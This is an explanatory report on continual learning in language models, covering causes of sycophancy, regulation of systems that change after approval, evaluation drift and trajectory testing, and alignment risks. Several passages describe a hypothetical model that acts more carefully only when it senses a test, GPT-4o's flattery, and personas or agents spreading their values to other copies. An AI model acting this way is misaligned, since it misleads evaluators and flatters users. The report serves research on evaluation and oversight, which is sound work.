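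No direct replication seems to have appeared. Later research has looked at the causes of sycophancy, of which feedback is only one. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of preference data in which agreement with a user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. It also cites evidence of sycophancy in models that had received only pre-training, although that finding did not hold for OpenAI's base models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examines both developers' example answers and preference data as possible sources.

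Changing a model's tone can have a similar effect. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised errors by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts and by 11.0 points when the user stated a belief. The flattery in GPT-4o may therefore have had more than one cause, as OpenAI suspected. Some of OpenAI's testers had worried about the new version's tone.

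### Do leading models now learn continuously from the public?

No leading general-purpose model appears to update itself through everyday use. The most direct statement of this is a year old. In December 2025, Wilf-Townsend, a law professor writing about how regulators would cope with changing models, found that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that did this. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* likewise explains that praising a chatbot during a conversation does not affect its weights.

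Companies were still launching separate models in late 2026, but much closer together. In September, *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) reported the launches of Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic and of GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI. GPT-6.1 Sol came a week after GPT-6 Sol. Users can't tell from a model's name alone whether its weights have changed, since GPT-4o kept its name through five major updates and OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 one in advance.

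Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a possible exception. Musk promised weekly improvements, which the vendor blog post *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* interpreted as continuous learning or rapid fine-tuning. Aigazine reports more specifically that xAI collected user feedback, trained on it, and ran A/B tests before each weekly release. Neither is a strong source. If Aigazine is right, Grok was updated through frequent snapshots, much like Composer, and its weights did not change during use. GPT-4o also passed this kind of A/B test.

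Even very large models can be updated often. During Composer 2's training, Cursor sent new weights to its inference servers after every step, and the changes to a trillion-weight model compressed to a few gigabytes. Goedecke argues in a blog post that the main difficulty is automating the learning, because training a model needs constant manual intervention. He adds that users might be unable to move to a better model without losing everything their current one had learned.

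According to Transformer, hostile users could easily teach such a model to be racist, and even well-meaning users could make it forget its original training. Some researchers think the forgetting can be solved. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls the problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, "totally curable". A cure would help a model keep its earlier training, but the model could still learn to flatter users who reward flattery.

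## Rules and tests for systems that change after approval

Cursor decides for itself what to test before each release of Composer. A regulator that approves a changing product has a harder job, because it must decide in advance which later versions its approval covers. American and European rules address this for certain products, and both rely on the developer to describe the changes beforehand. The approaches for general-purpose models are mostly proposals, and hardly any of these have been tried on a system in public use.

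### How an evaluation expires

An evaluation describes the version of a system that evaluators tested. If the system then learns from its users, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues, the evaluation becomes less accurate over time, since every interaction may move the system further from what the report describes. Its hypothetical CodeBot could begin to refuse less often as it tries to satisfy people. It could also get better at exploiting software flaws by discussing them with security researchers who have good reasons to ask. A report that rated its hacking skill as limited would then be wrong, even if CodeBot still refused the same requests. CodeBot might also learn which questions sound like a test and become more careful only when answering those.

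Accidents also become harder to investigate, because the fault could lie in the original training, in what the system learned later, or in how the two interacted.

Chan, who lectured on the problem in 2025, sees two difficulties with repeated testing as a remedy. Current evaluations cost too much to run continually, and a model that takes the same tests repeatedly may overfit to them, especially if the results influence what it learns. Evaluators can stop the model from learning the questions by testing a copy with learning switched off. But the developer may still keep whichever updates score best, which over many rounds favours updates that happen to suit the test.

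Chan suggests some checks that take fewer resources. Classifiers can screen a system while people use it, and probes that examine a model's internal activity do this about as well as a language model with a fraction of the computing power. Metamorphic testing checks whether a system treats two related inputs alike, so testers don't need to know the correct answer. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, even after the laws have changed. A tester could also send a chatbot one harmful request in two wordings, but a chatbot that had started to fulfil both would pass. Chan says researchers have not yet applied these checks to continual learning, and expects them to be insufficient by themselves.

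### A plan for changes, approved with the device

A medical device manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without applying again, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's summary, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024). The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan include the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact.

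Suppose a company sells software that marks suspected cancers on chest scans.

| Part of the plan | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retrain up to four times a year on new scans from the same types of scanner. The purpose stays the same. |
| Method | Test each version on 200 scans with cancer and 1,000 without, none of them used in training. Release it only if it finds at least 92 per cent of the cancers and wrongly marks at most 10 per cent of the healthy scans. Otherwise keep the old version. |
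| Impact assessment | Missed cancers delay treatment and false marks lead to needless biopsies. The two limits restrict both, and hospitals can return to the old version within a day. |

*An invented example with the three parts that the FDA recommends.*

The first retrained version finds 94 per cent of the cancers and wrongly marks 9 per cent of the healthy scans, so the company releases it. The next finds 95 per cent but wrongly marks 12 per cent, so the company can't release it under the plan, although some doctors might prefer it. If the company also wants the software to look for heart disease, it has to go back to the FDA, because the plan doesn't cover that.

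The limits in this plan are fixed, which prevents the gradual decline that can occur when a company compares each version only with the last one. A bad version can still pass by luck. One that really detects 90 per cent of cancers has about a one in five chance of finding 92 per cent or more in a sample of 200. This risk is tolerable with four updates a year, but a company that tried a new version every day would probably get a bad one through before long. A plan for rapid learning would therefore need larger or fresh test sets.

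Manufacturers can use such plans now. The FDA published its guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance is a set of recommendations, but a company needs an FDA-authorised plan to change a device without a new application.

The approach suits a device with one narrow job and a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot has thousands of uses, and its developer would struggle to list the planned changes or agree on a pass mark for each.

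### What the EU AI Act requires of systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices, and AI for listed uses such as hiring and education. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains the definition in Article 3. A modification is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose.

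Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider fixed them in advance and documented them. Recital 128 adds that the provider must have assessed those changes during the conformity assessment. According to CERRE, learning that goes beyond the limits in the risk assessment could lose this exemption.

This resembles the American plan, but the provider may have more freedom to set its own limits. When the European Union amended the Act in July 2026, it noted that among the listed uses, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body. A company that sells hiring software therefore assesses its own product, though the authorities can investigate later. CERRE points out that providers must choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A broader assessment covers more future changes, so a company that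 assesses itself has a reason to make it broad.

Article 15 deals with feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence the data it learns from later. The text reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu requires developers to eliminate the risk that biased outputs will do this, or "reduce [it] as far as possible". For example, suppose two groups of applicants are equally large and equally able, but a company's hiring software gives group A 55 per cent of the interviews. The company retrains the software on the people it interviewed and hired, who include more of group A. If every retraining multiplies the odds in favour of group A by the same ratio as the first version did, five retrainings raise its share of interviews to 77 per cent.

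The Act gives no figure for how much of this is acceptable. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions, which include this rule. The rule also refers to biased outputs, so it isn't clear that it would cover an agent that gradually refuses fewer requests.

#### A harmless update that breaks something else

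CERRE describes a hospital with four AI systems from different companies. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and System C uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The maker of A retrains it on data from more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. A plan approved in advance covers the update, so the update probably isn't a substantial modification.

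But C's designers tuned its alarms to the old scores. Suppose A used to rate 200 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk and now rates only 120 as high-risk. The other 80 get the looser alarm settings, although nobody has changed C and no company has broken its plan. Assessing each system on its own would not reveal this.

Even for a single system, the line between routine maintenance and substantial modification is unclear. An HR department might retrain its software on the past year's job applications, with small side effects for some groups. CERRE does not say which this is, and recommends that official guidelines include criteria and worked examples. The Commission was still preparing guidelines in June 2026.

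#### When the rules take effect

The feedback-loop rule in Article 15 does not yet apply. It was due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but the European Union's amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. This second group includes medical devices, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

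Article 43 is in a part of the Act that the postponement doesn't cover, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. It can have little effect yet, because the regulation postponed the requirements that a conformity assessment checks.

Systems already on the market when the requirements take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This exemption is hard to apply to an older system that keeps learning, because its developer may never have completed an assessment under the Act, so there may be no record of which changes were planned.

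General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside these provisions. CERRE notes that they generally have no initial conformity assessment to compare a later version against. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o sycophantic would probably not have triggered a new assessment, even if the whole Act had been in force.

### Limits on drift and records of updates

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests several rules that could cover general-purpose systems, and says that none of them is fully developed.

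A drift bound would require a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of the tested version, and to be evaluated again if it exceeded that distance. Choosing that distance is difficult. Changes in the weights are easy to measure, but even a small one can reverse a decision. Regulators could instead limit changes in behaviour, for instance by requiring the refusal rate on 500 harmful requests to stay within three percentage points of the original. Chance would usually move a rate of 96 per cent by about one point, so such a test would catch most large declines. It could miss a model that had begun to explain how to make one poison, if only four of the 500 requests were about it.

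Mandatory update logs would record what a model learned and when. Investigators could use them to look for the origin of an unwanted behavior, and an operator could restore the weights from before an attack and replay the legitimate inputs. But for a chatbot, those inputs are people's conversations, so a log detailed enough for replay would also contain a large amount of private information.

Another proposal is to separate the stable components that hold the safety behaviour from those that can learn. *SafeAnchor* tested a similar idea by protecting particular directions in a model's weights, which slowed the loss of safety but did not stop it.

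Under continuous certification, regulators would watch a model's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once. They would need ongoing access to its weights and training data rather than just a report before launch.

The Initiative also hopes that evaluators could monitor the mechanisms behind refusals. If researchers had identified 50 internal features that produce refusals, they could check them after every update instead of trying thousands of prompts, and might notice damage before it affected behaviour. But current methods mostly describe fixed models. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also found with Mistral that an intact mechanism doesn't guarantee safe behaviour.

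### Testing paths instead of snapshots

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating how a system's behavioural profile, meaning its measured capabilities and propensities, changes as it learns from experience. Before release, evaluators would identify the profiles a system could reach and estimate how likely each is under ordinary or hostile use. After release, they would forecast how an individual copy's profile would change.

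Evaluators would build the map in a sandbox, a controlled setting where the system learns through long simulated use. They might script the inputs, simulate users who react to what the system does, or let the system choose its next task. They would periodically pause the system's learning, measure the profile, and then let it resume.

To test an assistant with a memory, evaluators could give each of 100 copies a different simulated user for 200 sessions, and send each copy 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests after every 20 sessions. That makes ten measurements per copy and 200,000 answers to judge. If the average refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96 to 93 per cent, that small decline could come from five copies that refuse only 40 per cent, while the other 95 still refuse 96 per cent. Tracking each copy separately would show whether this had happened.

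The same records could train a predictive monitor. The monitor would use a copy's current state and upcoming inputs to forecast the copy's profile at the next step or much later, and would estimate the uncertainty of each forecast. These estimates should be calibrated, so that about one in ten of the copies given a 10 per cent chance of serious decline go on to decline seriously. The monitor should also raise a warning when a copy becomes hard to predict or seems to be under attack.

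Nobody has built the whole system, but researchers have tried the measuring part on a small scale. Das and colleagues switched off updating before they tested the assistants in *SEABench*, and Shao and colleagues tested their simulated customer-service agent every ten rounds. Both groups found failures that a single test at release could have missed, but neither attempted a forecast.

### Why forecasts could fail

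Small differences might grow too fast for prediction. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where tiny errors in today's measurements eventually ruin the forecast even if the equations are perfect. If the gap between two nearly identical copies doubles at each session, then after n sessions

gap = starting gap × 2ⁿ

A starting gap of 0.001 reaches 1 after about ten sessions. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten more sessions. If evaluations ever carry expiry dates, a limit like this might determine them.

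A system can also have several stable outcomes, or attractors. For example, one copy of an assistant might retrieve cautious lessons from its memory, act cautiously, and save more cautious lessons. By chance, another copy might save a few hasty lessons in its first week, which lead to more hasty ones. Each copy settles into its habit, so watching the first for a year would not reveal how the second behaves.

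Running more simulations helps, but slowly. If evaluators run 300 independent simulations and none ends badly, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of such runs would end badly. On a service with ten million users, 1 per cent is still 100,000 people. The calculation also assumes that simulated users behave like real ones, but an attacker will look for the paths that the simulations missed.

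A system could have either problem, both or neither. One example proves that a problem exists, but no number of passed tests can prove that it doesn't.

#### Building systems that are easier to predict

Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want developers to choose learning methods that evaluators can test. They mention gates that decide when a system may adapt, and circuit breakers that pause learning or undo it. They also suggest contractive updates, which bring different states closer together:

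‖g(z, x) − g(z′, x)‖ ≤ c‖z − z′‖, with c < 1

Here z and z′ are the internal states of two copies, x is an input that both receive, and g is the rule that updates the state. With c = 0.9, 20 identical inputs shrink the difference between the copies to at most about 12 per cent of its original size. The difference therefore can't grow as it does in the weather example, and two copies that receive the same inputs can't settle into different habits.

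The drawback of contraction is that whatever a system learned earlier fades at the same rate. A correction from 20 updates ago would keep at most 12 per cent of its effect unless something renewed it, yet people want an assistant that learns largely because they want it to remember. Contraction also doesn't ensure that the state that systems converge to is safe.

#### Objections and replies

One objection is that the project is hopeless because every general-purpose system that learns will be chaotic and have many attractors. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that only experiments can settle this, and that evaluators should start with the agents and memories people already use. This is a fair reason to begin, but their own point about proof weakens it, because experiments could show that a particular system behaves this way much more easily than they could show that it doesn't.

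Pacchiardi and colleagues would keep existing filters on harmful outputs, but they expect learning systems to develop new tendencies that filters miss or catch too late. Critics might say the filters are enough because they work however the model has changed, but a filter for dangerous content would probably not have blocked GPT-4o's flattery.

One objection to relying on red-teaming to explore what a model could become is that it ignores how a particular copy is being used. Another option is to test the system fully after each step, as researchers do in traditional online learning. That works for a few well-defined tasks, but becomes impossible when a general-purpose system learns separately from every user.

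The last objection is that nobody can test agents thoroughly even now, because users keep building new ones around the same model. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept much of this and argue that such agents need trajectory testing too.

### Updates that people can read and undo

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a sequence of six LessWrong posts by Subramani and colleagues from 2026, also focuses on the choice of learning method. The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, favours updates that are bounded, so that an agent stays close to the tested version, and legible, which usually means that people can read them as text. If an agent with removable memories goes wrong, its operator can remove them and return to the tested model.

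Testing weight-based learning before release is especially hard because an agent's memories may eventually hold months of experience. Evaluators could write an artificial memory of the same size, but they would struggle to imitate the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real work. Developers also sometimes remove dangerous information from a model's training data, but an agent that keeps learning could acquire it again after release, even from someone who supplies it one harmless-looking piece at a time.

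#### How goals might change

The post takes the idea of value systematisation from Richard Ngo. It describes an agent coming to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. His example is a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, caring mainly about total welfare. This change may lead to kinder treatment of animals, or to something most people would find monstrous.

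Several things could start this process in an AI agent. Its goals may conflict, as when being helpful means being less honest, and it may respond by ranking one above the other. It may face a situation where nobody's preferences are clear. A new belief about the world could change what it values, as the philosopher Derek Parfit's view of personal identity led him to care less about the boundary between himself and others. Developers may also encourage reflection. Anthropic's constitution for Claude expresses the hope that Claude will examine its values and find that it endorses them.

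An agent that learns can save its conclusions and act on them for months, instead of losing them when the conversation ends. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* acknowledges that other researchers doubt agents will question their goals, because an agent can reflect on how to reach a goal without asking whether it is worthwhile. The paper's reply is that large goals contain smaller ones, so a capable agent needs the habit of questioning goals anyway. No experiment has yet shown whether this habit would extend to the agent's deepest values.

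Saved values could also spread between agents. Several coding agents may already share one file of instructions, and future copies might share a whole memory or the same weight updates. Alex Mallen, whose argument the post adopts, thinks some values would spread more readily than others. An agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass that desire on, unlike one that only wants to finish a spreadsheet. The closest real cases are chatbot personas that persuaded users to post text online that would recreate the persona elsewhere. Those personas relied on people to spread them, so they are only indirect evidence of how values would spread through shared memory.

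Text is riskier in one way, because an agent can copy a file much more easily than it can steal its own weights. According to the post, opaque shared memories are still the greater danger. But reviewers can also miss problems in readable memories. The household agents that became less safe had learned from lessons that any reviewer would have approved.

#### What learning could improve

Continual learning might also help with alignment. If an agent's memory is written in plain language, monitors can read it as well as the agent's actions and its reasoning at the time. An agent that remembers what it did last month could, if honest, explain more fully why it did it. And if an agent misbehaves in a situation nobody foresaw, its developer could quickly make a lasting correction. That might work better than adding another line to the agent's standing instructions, though the post leaves open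 whether methods that teach skills effectively will teach good behaviour equally well.

### Does open-ended learning need new weights?

The case for readable notes depends on notes being enough, and Steven Byrnes, whom *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes at length, thinks they are not. Byrnes is thinking of how people, since about 30,000 BC, have invented new fields and built further fields on them, with nobody supplying the answers from outside. Byrnes believes that language models can't do this at all, but that if they can, their weights will have to keep changing. Otherwise a model would have to hold centuries of discoveries in its context window, including whole ways of thinking absent from its training, and Byrnes argues that models handle large amounts of unfamiliar, interconnected material badly.

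This claim is about a very ambitious kind of learning, in which each new field has to build on the last, so a model that solves one famous problem with fixed weights doesn't refute it. It also doesn't show that an office assistant needs anything more than notes. Subramani and colleagues see a strong case that some effective learning requires weight updates, but they think bounded, readable updates may be enough for most jobs, with unbounded ones reserved for problems such as cancer research.

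The third post predicts that, without competitive pressure, companies will keep agents with unbounded updates mostly to themselves and a few trusted partners, and give everyone else fixed snapshots that evaluators have tested. The companies' own staff would then work with versions that had changed since their last test. Competition could upset this division if agents with unbounded updates prove much more capable and someone releases one that anybody can download, because companies that had held back would then have a reason to release theirs.
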